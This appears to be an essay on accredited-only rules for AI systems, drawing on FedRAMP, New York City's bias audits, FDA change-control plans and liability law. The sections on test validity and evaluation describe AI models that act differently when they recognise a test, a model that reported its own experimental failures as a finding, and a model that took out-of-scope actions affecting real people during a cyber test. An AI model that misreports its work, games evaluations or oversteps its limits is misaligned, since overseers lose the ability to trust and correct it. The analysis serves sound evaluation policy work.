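Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reports that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to obtain a full FedRAMP 20x certification at the class closest to the old "moderate" level. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government hold certifications from the pilot, and nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, have begun the process. These certifications cover the security of the cloud service, so an agency cannot use them to judge whether the AI gives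 accurate or fair answers.

It is unclear whether the faster reviews are as thorough. In March 2026 ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. People who had worked for the programme called it little more than a rubber stamp. The GSA replied that FedRAMP's role is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. But agencies often lack the staff to make that judgment, which was one reason for having a central programme.

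Agencies can also reduce the effect of delay by letting suppliers win contracts before they are certified. In July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs told its staff that cloud suppliers did not need an existing FedRAMP certification to compete for or win a contract, as Edwards (2026) reports in *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*. Suppliers must submit their security documents after the award. This should help new companies, which can secure a customer before they pay for certification. But an agency that has planned around a product has a reason to want it to pass.

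### Approval of a product that agencies already relied on

Microsoft's GCC High shows how strong this pressure can become. The product is a set of cloud services, including email and the meeting software Teams, for sensitive government data. The Justice Department did its own review and began to deploy GCC High in early 2020, as FedRAMP's rules allowed. FedRAMP started a separate review that April and asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the system encrypted data as it moved between servers.

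According to ProPublica, FedRAMP never received diagrams as detailed as it wanted. Its staff spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. In October 2023 the programme's interim director ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. Microsoft objected, and at a meeting that December the Justice Department's chief information officer sided with Microsoft.

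A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in the summer of 2024. The new team reviewed only two of the product's many services, but found basic problems with how Microsoft looked for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised the product on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. In its summary of the decision, FedRAMP noted that a refusal would affect the agencies already using the product.

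Microsoft disputes much of this account. It says it provided comprehensive documentation. John Bergin, its representative in the talks, said FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted. He also argued that FedRAMP should accept the private assessors' findings because it approves those assessors.

The assessors' reported doubts about their work weaken that argument. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that two firms hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted they could not get the information they needed. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to report such concerns in confidence because it knew they might not want to criticise a paying client openly.

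The root cause was that agencies could use the product throughout the review. By 2024 it had spread across the government and the defence industry, so FedRAMP could no longer refuse it without disrupting its users. A strict ban on use during the review would also have had a drawback, because the Justice Department thought the product was better than its old data centres.

An AI regime would have this problem from its first day, because deployers already rely on many unaccredited systems. The approving authority could give those systems permission that expires on a fixed date, and bar new customers from adopting a system if its developer withheld information. It should also decide in advance how much time deployers would get to switch products if a system failed.

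### Encryption modules and security patches

A cryptographic module is the software or hardware that encrypts data. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use modules validated under a standard called FIPS 140. The module's developer pays an accredited laboratory to test it. Officials from the US and Canadian governments then review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate.

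By 2024, modules commonly waited more than a year for government review after the laboratory had finished its work. The programme responded by giving some modules a shorter review and an interim certificate that lasts two years instead of the usual five. Adding private laboratories would not have shortened the wait, because the delay was in the public office that checked their work. The same could happen in an AI regime if the approving authority reviewed every assessment itself. The authority could avoid this by letting the assessor's decision take effect at once and checking a sample afterwards.

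Delays in one scheme can also hold up another. A cloud service must use compliant encryption to obtain a FedRAMP authorisation, and two of the providers GAO surveyed had to change their encryption to meet the latest version of FIPS 140. In January 2024 FedRAMP's acting director could not tell GAO when guidance on that version would appear. AI products could face similar delays if, for example, a hospital's diagnostic system had to wait for accreditation until the general-purpose model inside it was accredited.

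The more serious problem is that a validation covers only a specific version of a module, so when a developer fixes a security flaw, the certificate does not cover the repaired version. Until that version is approved, an agency may have to choose between using a validated module with a known flaw and breaking the rule by using the repaired one.

In December 2013 the OpenSSL project, which maintains widely used free encryption software, decided to leave a bug in its validated module because even a small correction would have required expensive retesting. The bug disabled a component that apparently nobody used, so the decision did little harm. If a flaw were more dangerous, requiring agencies to use only validated modules could make them less secure. FedRAMP changed its policy in 2025 so that cloud providers could use patched versions of validated modules. A rule allowing only accredited AI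 systems would need a similar exception for urgent repairs, especially because developers update AI systems often.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tools. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study of the auditors, describes the law as the first to require independent audits of algorithmic bias for commercial companies.

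The auditor mainly compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. A common rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires an audit but sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 may keep using the tool, although applicants could still sue under other laws. The law is weaker than an accredited-only rule because a tool can be used whatever its audit result.

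Few employers appear to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found reports from 18 (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent). Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later found 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, as of early November 2024.

These figures do not mean that 95 percent of the employers broke the law, because an employer that does not use a covered tool has nothing to publish. Employers also have broad discretion to decide whether the law applies to them, as PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* notes. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer uses no AI, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

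The city's enforcement did not resolve this uncertainty. In a December 2025 audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*.

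In a statement reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller said that the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish audits. The Comptroller also criticised how the city handled complaints. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law, because applicants who do not know that a program rejected them have no reason to complain. The city has since promised more proactive enforcement.

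Higher fines alone would probably not have helped, because employers had little to fear mainly because the city was unlikely to catch them. The penalty is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year of it could already cost an employer more than $500,000.

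Columbia News Service reports that some employers responded to the law by using less AI in hiring. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the AI. A manager who reads applications may be more biased than the AI, and the law does not require audits of managers' decisions.

A government could make such a rule easier to enforce by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a yearly declaration, even if it uses no covered tools. Failing to file would then itself be a violation, and inspectors could check a random sample of the employers that declared no use. The government could also require tool suppliers to give it a list of their customers.

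### Electrical equipment in the workplace

US workplace rules on electrical equipment appear to work better. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use approved equipment, which for most products means that a nationally recognised testing laboratory, such as UL, has tested and certified the design. OSHA decides which laboratories to recognise. The manufacturer pays the laboratory, which must be independent of manufacturers and employers.

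An employer can usually comply by buying equipment that carries a recognised laboratory's mark. The laboratory also inspects the factory to check that new units match the design it tested, so the certificate does not depend on one sample that the manufacturer prepared for the test.

The evidence that the system works is mostly indirect, because there is little unmarked equipment to compare with marked equipment, and workplaces have become safer for many other reasons. Some employers still break the rule, but marked products are widely available from competing suppliers, and employers seldom have to wait for certification before buying ordinary equipment.

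One reason is that electrical products are stable. A drill that passes in January works the same way in June unless someone modifies or damages it. A manufacturer can sell the same design for years, so certification adds little to the cost of each unit. An AI developer may replace its model several times a year and have to pay for at least part of the assessment each time.

Laboratories also have settled tests. They can measure how hot a motor gets or whether current leaks into a metal case, and decades of experience have shown which measurements matter. Two competent laboratories should get similar results. Assessors still disagree about what to test in many AI systems, and a good score may not predict how well a system performs in a particular workplace.

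Electrical failures are also hard to hide. When a machine shocks a worker or starts a fire, investigators can often trace the cause, and the manufacturer and the laboratory both risk their reputations. This may explain why having manufacturers pay for the testing has caused less trouble for electrical products than the same arrangement has for pollution audits. A biased hiring tool, however, can reject thousands of people without any of them discovering the fault.

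Local electrical codes, insurers and retailers often require the laboratories' marks too, so an employer would find it inconvenient to buy unapproved equipment even if OSHA never inspected. An AI rule that insurers and large buyers also enforced through their contracts would need fewer government inspectors.

OSHA's rules also make exceptions for products that do not fit the normal procedure. If no recognised laboratory tests a type of equipment, another federal agency or a state or local safety authority can approve it. For custom-made equipment, the employer can rely on the manufacturer's test data but must keep the data for inspection. An AI regime could make similar exceptions for a system that a hospital builds for its own use or for a new type of product that no assessor yet knows how to test. The exceptions would have to be narrow, or developers would describe ordinary products as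 custom-made.

An accredited-only rule is more likely to work for single-task AI systems, which resemble electrical equipment more than general-purpose assistants do. A program that looks for fractures in X-rays, for example, can stay unchanged between planned updates, and doctors can check its answers against later diagnoses. A general-purpose assistant changes often and has too many uses to test fully.

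### Starting an AI rule without a shortage

Even for suitable products, whether deployers obey the rule could depend on when it starts. Suppose that 1,000 systems need accreditation and the approved assessors can complete 25 assessments a month. The last system would wait 40 months, even if no developer released a new product or an update. A government that enforced the rule from the first day would take useful products away from deployers. If it instead ignored violations, as OMB did with FedRAMP, deployers would learn that the rule was optional.

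The order of assessment would also affect competition. If assessors started with the most widely used systems, they would protect the most people soonest, but established companies would enter the restricted market before start-ups. The authority could reserve some places for small developers or choose among them by lottery. It could also begin with one high-risk use and add others only when the waiting time fell below a published limit, such as three months.

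Deployers would need at least two or three accredited products for each use before a ban on unaccredited ones began. If there were only one, its supplier could raise prices, and withdrawing its accreditation would be as hard for the authority as refusing Microsoft's was for FedRAMP.

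## Can a certificate describe an AI system that keeps changing?

A certificate can describe a changing AI system only if it covers a named version doing a named job and lapses when either changes significantly. Current tests can't support a broader certificate, such as one stating that a product is safe. But narrow certificates go out of date quickly, and a developer may release a new version before an assessor has finished assessing the old one.

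### Whether test scores predict real work

A test is valid for a certificate if a good result is strong evidence that the certified claim is true. Unlike electrical laboratories, AI assessors usually have to predict how a system will behave in thousands of real cases from its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed marking method.

Benchmark scores can be a poor guide to real work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and marked the results as it would an employee's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's own index of many benchmarks.

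*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives some reasons for the gap. Benchmarks often compare new models with older ones instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. An average can also hide a serious mistake. In one of Epoch's earlier tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with the limit on answer length set so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

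Rankings also depend on the mix of tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but found it bad at software engineering. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) found a similar pattern in an earlier OpenAI model. A single overall grade would therefore be of little use to a company that wanted an AI system to write software.

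Assessors can avoid much of this problem by testing the job the certificate names. Epoch's method is slower than running a benchmark, but it can support a narrow claim. Epoch dropped one simple chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An assessor could reasonably certify a model for making such charts but refuse to certify it for a researcher's whole job.

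### Why safety is harder to certify than competence

To certify that a system is safe, an assessor has to show that it will not do certain things, but a model may fail to do them in a test only because the test was poor. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described such capabilities as harder to measure than before. If an assessor has no tasks left that are too hard for a model, it cannot certify that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

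An assessor may agree with a developer's conclusion but find the evidence for it weak. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims that their developers did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

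Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gave reviewers much more access to the company's data, but still left room for disagreement. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

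A simple pass would have hidden these doubts. A certificate for an advanced model should state how confident the assessor is and why. If the reason is that the model is not yet capable enough to do much harm, the certificate should not carry over to a more capable successor. These reviews concern catastrophic risks at a leading developer, but most deployers need to know something narrower, such as whether a program finds fractures in X-rays. Showing that it does is much easier than showing that a general-purpose model has no dangerous aims.

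### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models can distinguish tests from real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92.

Recognising a test can also change what a model does. In a 2025 study of covert rule-breaking, Schoen and colleagues found that models broke rules less often when their written reasoning showed that they thought they were being tested. The researchers then altered that reasoning and found evidence that the belief itself caused the better behaviour. Hospital staff also seem to take more care while inspectors are present, but a model may recognise every test an assessor runs.

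Those studies used models that developers have since replaced, but the problem remains. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Good results can also be hard to interpret, as a dispute in October 2026 shows. During a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test was the reason, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports.

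Assessors can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real cases. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in ordinary use. If it makes unsafe suggestions in 1 percent of real conversations but never in similar tests, the test result is not reliable. This comparison is possible only after people have started using the system, which is a reason to treat a first certificate as provisional. The problem of models recognising tests hardly arises for a program that only scores X-rays.

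### Audits that stop at the model

A valid test of a model may miss faults in the system built on it. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. In a hospital, for example, a test of a diagnostic model alone would not detect patient records reaching it in the wrong format, doctors misreading its advice, or one AI system passing a faulty summary to another.

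One review selected 58 documents on AI audits from a pool of 4,259. Most of the audits had no independent outside auditor, and nearly three-quarters took an internal approach. Fewer than 5 percent referred to an established standard or certification. Some documents treated the model as the whole system. One was presented as an audit of systems that classify skin cancers but measured only how accurately the model classified images.

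The review by Davis and colleagues suggests that a regulator introducing an accredited-only rule now would have few tested audit methods to adopt. About two-thirds of the documents reviewed proposed or outlined a method instead of applying an existing one. The search, in November 2024, covered mainly academic databases, so the review does not show how commercial auditors work. Davis and colleagues attribute much of the weakness in auditing to limited access, since the parts of a system often belong to different companies and only about a quarter of the audits involved outside suppliers. An approving authority could require every supplier of an important component to agree to cooperate before an assessor begins work.

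### The evaluation boundary

One certificate cannot adequately cover a model's use for both drafting emails and screening job applicants. The sender can correct a clumsy email, but applicants whom the model wrongly rejects may miss out on a job without learning why.

Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to an "evaluation boundary", a written description of what the assessor examined and under what conditions. The table lists what they want the record to specify, with invented entries for a hiring tool.

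| What the record specifies | Example for a hiring tool |
|---|---|
| The system, its version, components and important connections | Version 4.2, the model inside it, its standing instructions and its link to the employer's staff database |
| Permitted and excluded uses, and the operating environment | Ranking applications for warehouse jobs; not for promotion or dismissal |
| Users, people affected and who makes the decision | Recruiters use it, applicants are affected, and a recruiter decides every rejection |
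| Data, outputs and outside tools that affect the result | Application forms in English; no social media |
| Controls and human oversight | A monthly check for bias; recruiters can override the ranking |
| What the assessor did not examine | Video interviews and the developer's security |

An employer that used this tool to choose people for redundancy would be using it for a purpose its accreditation didn't cover, even though it had bought an accredited product. Inspectors would therefore have to check how a deployer used a system as well as which one it had bought.

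The main objection is the number of certificates. A product with five uses in ten kinds of workplace could need 50. Kalkar and colleagues would limit the number by requiring independent assessment only where the risk justifies it. They would judge the risk by factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be, how much the system does on its own, and whether people can contest its decisions.

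They also note that verification can take place at several points, including before a model's release, when a company builds a product on it, and when a deployer installs that product. Under an accredited-only rule, an approved assessor could examine the product once for each high-risk use, and each deployer could then run a short test on its own cases before relying on it.

### A sepsis tool at a new hospital

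A clinical tool from the 2010s shows why the local test matters. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sold a model that warned hospitals which patients might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported that, in about 38,000 hospital stays there, the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63 percent of the time. Chance alone would give 50 percent, and Epic had reported between 76 and 83 percent.

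At the alert level the researchers tested, the tool missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays. Some of the gap with Epic's figures may reflect different definitions of when sepsis begins, but a hospital relying on the published figures would still have expected much better warnings than it got.

Later evidence is more favourable. In a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, patients whose staff received the tool's alerts got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for other patients. The trial shows that a tool with poor figures at one hospital can be useful at another if staff respond well, but it measured the alerts together with the response of doctors and pharmacists, so it does not show that the tool was more accurate in Cleveland. Epic also revised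 the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records, so the Michigan figures come from a version that it has since replaced.

A small local test can find a failure as serious as Michigan's. Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis tool on the old records of 50 patients who had sepsis, and it catches 17 of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate would be about 21 to 47 percent, which is too low for most hospitals to accept. The same test could not reliably distinguish a tool that catches 80 percent of cases from one that catches 75 percent. Local testing can therefore screen out tools that are badly unsuited to a hospital, while the approved assessor makes the finer comparisons.

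Training the tool on each hospital's records also means that no two hospitals run quite the same model. A national certificate would therefore have to cover the training procedure and the range of results it may produce.

### When releases outpace assessments

Suppose a supplier sells hospitals a system that sorts referral letters by urgency. The supplier releases a new version every eight weeks. An approved assessor starts examining each version on the day of its release and needs 12 weeks to finish.

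| Version | Released | Accredited | Newest version by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Week 0 | Week 12 | 2 |
| 2 | Week 8 | Week 20 | 3 |
| 3 | Week 16 | Week 28 | 4 |
| 4 | Week 24 | Week 36 | 5 |

A hospital that may use only accredited versions is always one or two versions behind. Each version is 12 weeks old by the time the hospital can adopt it. More assessors would help only if they shortened each assessment to less than eight weeks.

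Whether the delay makes patients safer depends on how often updates introduce new faults. Suppose the accredited version wrongly marks 20 urgent letters as routine in every 1,000 letters. A normal new version reduces this to 15, but one release in ten has a new fault that raises it to 80. A hospital that always installs the newest version can expect:

(0.9 × 15) + (0.1 × 80) = 21.5 missed letters per 1,000

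That is slightly worse than staying with the accredited version. But if only one release in 20 were faulty, the average would fall to about 18 and waiting would do more harm than good. The two policies are equal when about one release in 13 is faulty. An approving authority would need data on how often a product's updates are faulty to know which policy is better for that product.

Real models can change at a similar pace. METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and its evaluation of the next version, Mythos 5.1, 12 weeks later. For the second evaluation, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to test the model. It called the result preliminary and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Evaluators can keep up with releases by doing less of their own testing, but a certificate that depends on the developer's figures gives a deployer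 less protection.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA can authorise some changes to a medical device in advance, so that it doesn't have to review every update. Under a December 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the tests each change must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one.

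Article 43 of the EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. If the provider specified a change at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation, the change does not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment.

An accredited-only rule could combine such plans with different levels of retesting. Suppose the supplier of the referral system makes six releases in 48 weeks:

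| Type of release | Number | Check required | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned change, such as retraining on recent letters | 4 | The supplier runs the agreed tests and the assessor reviews the results | 1 week |
| New tool or source of data | 1 | The assessor tests the functions affected | 4 weeks |
| New underlying model | 1 | Full assessment | 12 weeks |

If the six releases are, in order, two planned changes, a new tool, a planned change, a new model and another planned change, the newest version is accredited for 7, 7, 4, 7, 0 and 4 weeks of the successive eight-week periods. The last planned change gets only four weeks because it has to wait until the model it builds on is accredited. Hospitals can therefore lawfully use the newest version for 29 of the 48 weeks, compared with none if every release needs a full assessment. The time spent on assessments falls from 72 weeks to 20, which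 would also reduce the cost.

Suppliers would have an incentive to describe major changes as planned ones. The authority could guard against this by having the assessor run every release on its own secret set of test letters. If the results changed by more than an agreed amount, the release would go up to the next level of testing, however the supplier had described the change.

Small changes can also add up. If each planned change is allowed to add one missed letter per 1,000 compared with the previous version, ten changes could add ten per 1,000. The supplier should therefore have to compare each release with the last fully assessed version.

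Deployers change systems too. A hospital might rewrite the system's standing instructions or connect it to the appointment diary, and either change could alter how it sorts letters. The certificate should list the settings a deployer may change without a new test. It should also let a supplier issue an urgent security fix immediately and have it tested afterwards, to avoid the problem federal agencies had with patches to encryption modules.

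Change plans suit products with one fixed task better than general-purpose models, because a manufacturer can predict how retraining will affect a program that reads X-rays, but a developer often cannot predict what a new general-purpose model will be able to do. In the example, the new underlying model still takes 12 weeks, and no change plan could safely have shortened that.

### Watching the system in use

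Brundage and colleagues would list the assumptions behind every audit finding and withdraw the finding automatically when an important one no longer held. They recommend occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, and extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the things that change fastest, such as a model's behaviour and settings.

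Monitoring would help the hospital with its referral letters. Suppose it handles 1,000 letters a week and a clinician rechecks a random 100 of them. On average, a normal version would miss between one and two urgent letters in the sample, and a faulty one about eight. If the hospital suspended the new version whenever the clinician found five or more missed urgent letters, it would have about a 90 percent chance of catching a faulty release in the first week. It would suspend a normal version in only about 2 percent of weeks.

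Without monitoring, a faulty release could stay in use for eight weeks and miss about 520 more urgent letters than a normal one. Catching it after a week would reduce that to about 65, but a clinician would have to read 100 letters every week. The check also works only because the clinician can quickly see when the system was wrong. An employer that rechecked rejected applications would be much less certain which ones the system should have accepted.

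A hospital that finds a fault also needs an earlier version to return to. Many deployers use a model through the developer's servers and do not control which version they receive, or whether they can use it at all. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Its only way to appeal was an online form. An accredited-only rule would need to require suppliers to keep the last accredited version available for a fixed period and to tell deployers before changing anything the certificate covers.

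### Certifying the organisation instead

An assessor can avoid some of these difficulties by certifying the company's procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide which controls it needs, check whether they work and correct failures. An outside auditor examines the records and interviews staff to see whether the organisation does this.

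ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, including what their auditors must know. An accreditation body can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It does not change who pays certifiers, so they still depend on fees from the organizations they certify.

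A management certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. The supplier in the referral example would make 19 releases in that time without needing a new certificate, as long as it kept following its procedures. Anthropic, for instance, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025 and has released many models since. The auditor also needs to predict less about how a model will behave, since the main evidence is what the organisation's staff have done.

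However, the certificate gives little information about any product. An auditor would check whether the referral supplier had a procedure for testing updates and had followed it, but not how many urgent letters the latest version misses. Each company also sets many of its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept, so two certified companies could sell products of very different quality. The general rules for certifiers forbid clients to put the management-system mark on a product, because buyers might think the product had passed a test. The Joint Commission's AI certification has the same limitation.

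A management certificate could still support an accredited-only rule if the authority used it together with product tests. A change plan relies on the supplier to run the agreed tests honestly, keep the results and report failures, and a management auditor can check whether the supplier does so. The authority could reserve the one-week procedure for suppliers whose records had passed such an audit, and require a longer test from the rest.

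## Who answers when an accredited system fails

Under most current laws, someone harmed by an accredited AI system can still sue its developer or deployer, because accreditation has little legal effect. Some proposals would change this and could leave an injured person with nobody to sue. Accreditation adds to the care taken only if the developer, deployer and assessor each remain responsible for the part they control.

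Suppose a hospital uses an accredited system to sort referral letters, and the system marks an urgent cancer referral as routine. The hospital can say that it bought an accredited product. The developer can say that an approved assessor found no fault and that the hospital changed the settings. The assessor can say that it worked for the developer and owed the patient no duty. An accredited-only rule strengthens the hospital's argument in particular, because the hospital could not lawfully have bought an unaccredited system.

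California's AB 316, which became law in October 2025, stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) analysed the bill before it passed.

### What a pass is worth in court

California legislators rewrote the liability clause of SB 813 several times, and the versions cover most of the effects certification could have on liability. The strongest version, from March 2025, made certification a defence to any claim for injury or property damage unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

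According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), this defence would have protected deployers and users as well as developers, even if they were negligent. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold either the company or the developer liable.

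The bill's author agreed to weaken the clause. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May 2025 version, in which deployers lost their protection and a court would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the claimant produced evidence to the contrary. By January 2026, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) listed no effect on liability in its summary of the bill, and the trade association TechNet objected that the bill lacked "clear incentives".

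The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes the amendment that produced the final wording. Under section 8898.4(b) of the signed law, reproduced by GovBuddy, an audit performed to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that someone's development, modification or use of AI caused harm. Because the clause covers use, deployers as well as developers can cite an audit. The clause does not require the audit to be favourable, so a patient might also cite one whose warnings a hospital had ignored.

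This probably changes little. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' association, had already pointed out that courts can consider whether a company followed industry standards.

Connecticut's pilot, which starts in October 2027, gives verified companies somewhat more specific help. According to the legislature's research office in *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), a court may admit evidence of verification when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage that the verification covered. The evidence is inadmissible if the company acted recklessly, misled the assessor about something important or failed to make a correction the assessor required.

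Verification has no effect when the attorney general or a state agency brings the case. It also seems not to help against a rejected job applicant who sues for discrimination, since a discrimination claim is normally neither a personal injury claim nor a property claim.

| Legal effect of a pass | Example | Position of the injured person |
|---|---|---|
| Near-complete defence | SB 813, March 2025 | Must prove intentional misconduct |
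| Presumption of reasonable care | SB 813, May 2025 | Must produce evidence against the developer's care; can sue the deployer as usual |
| Admissible evidence, with conditions | Connecticut pilot | Must prove the case as usual; the company may cite its verification |
| Relevant but not conclusive | SB 813 as signed | Must prove the case as usual; either side may cite an audit |

US law gives the makers of some medical devices a strong defence. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst during a heart procedure. The Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of the device barred the patient's claims under state law, because they would have imposed requirements different from the FDA's. But this protection follows the agency's most demanding review, in which government scientists examine the evidence for safety and effectiveness. Most AI medical devices go through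 a lighter review that does not give this protection. The case is much weaker for giving it to a product that only a private assessor has examined.

### Whether protection encourages or weakens care

The main argument for legal protection is that it persuades companies to volunteer for assessment. Fathom, the sponsor of California's 2025 bill, SB 813, says Connecticut's evidentiary support creates "a meaningful market incentive". Academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 also hoped that legal clarity would help people trust and adopt AI. Fathom told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it was one of a handful of bodies likely to qualify as an assessor, so it had an interest in the bill's outcome.

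This argument largely disappears under an accredited-only rule. Developers would already need accreditation to sell their products, so the government would not have to offer them protection from lawsuits.

A better argument for protecting deployers is that a small clinic cannot find a hidden fault that a specialist assessor missed. It seems unfair to call the clinic careless for choosing a product from the government's list. But the clinic needs protection only for that choice. It should still have to answer for ignoring warnings or using the product for something the certificate excludes.

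The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that broad protection would make companies less careful. A certified developer would have little financial reason to do more than certification required. Deployers would have a reason not to look for dangers, since a company that knows about a fault is easier to accuse of intentional harm.

Protection from liability can change a deployer's decision about whether to check an accredited system. Suppose a hospital could prevent $500,000 of harm to patients each year by spending $200,000 on checking a sample of the system's decisions. If injured patients could recover their full losses in court, the checks would save the hospital $300,000 after their cost. If accreditation limited patients to recovering a third of their losses, the checks would save only about $167,000 in damages, less than they cost. With a weaker protection that let patients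 recover half, the checks would save $250,000 in damages and still be worthwhile.

Real hospitals also care about their patients and reputations, and many injured people never sue even without such a law. The committee was therefore predicting the effect of incentives, and it offered no data on how companies behave after certification. Still, a legislature that wants deployers to monitor accredited systems should be cautious about removing one of their reasons to do so.

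### Protecting the assessor from lawsuits

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would protect assessors more than any of these measures protects companies. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. An assessor would therefore be immune if it carelessly skipped an important test, but probably not if it knowingly falsified a test result.

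Assessors have good reason to fear liability. A single fault in a widely used model could lead to claims far larger than an assessor's assets, and insurers might refuse to cover the risk. Developers might also sue assessors that fail their products, which could discourage honest reports.

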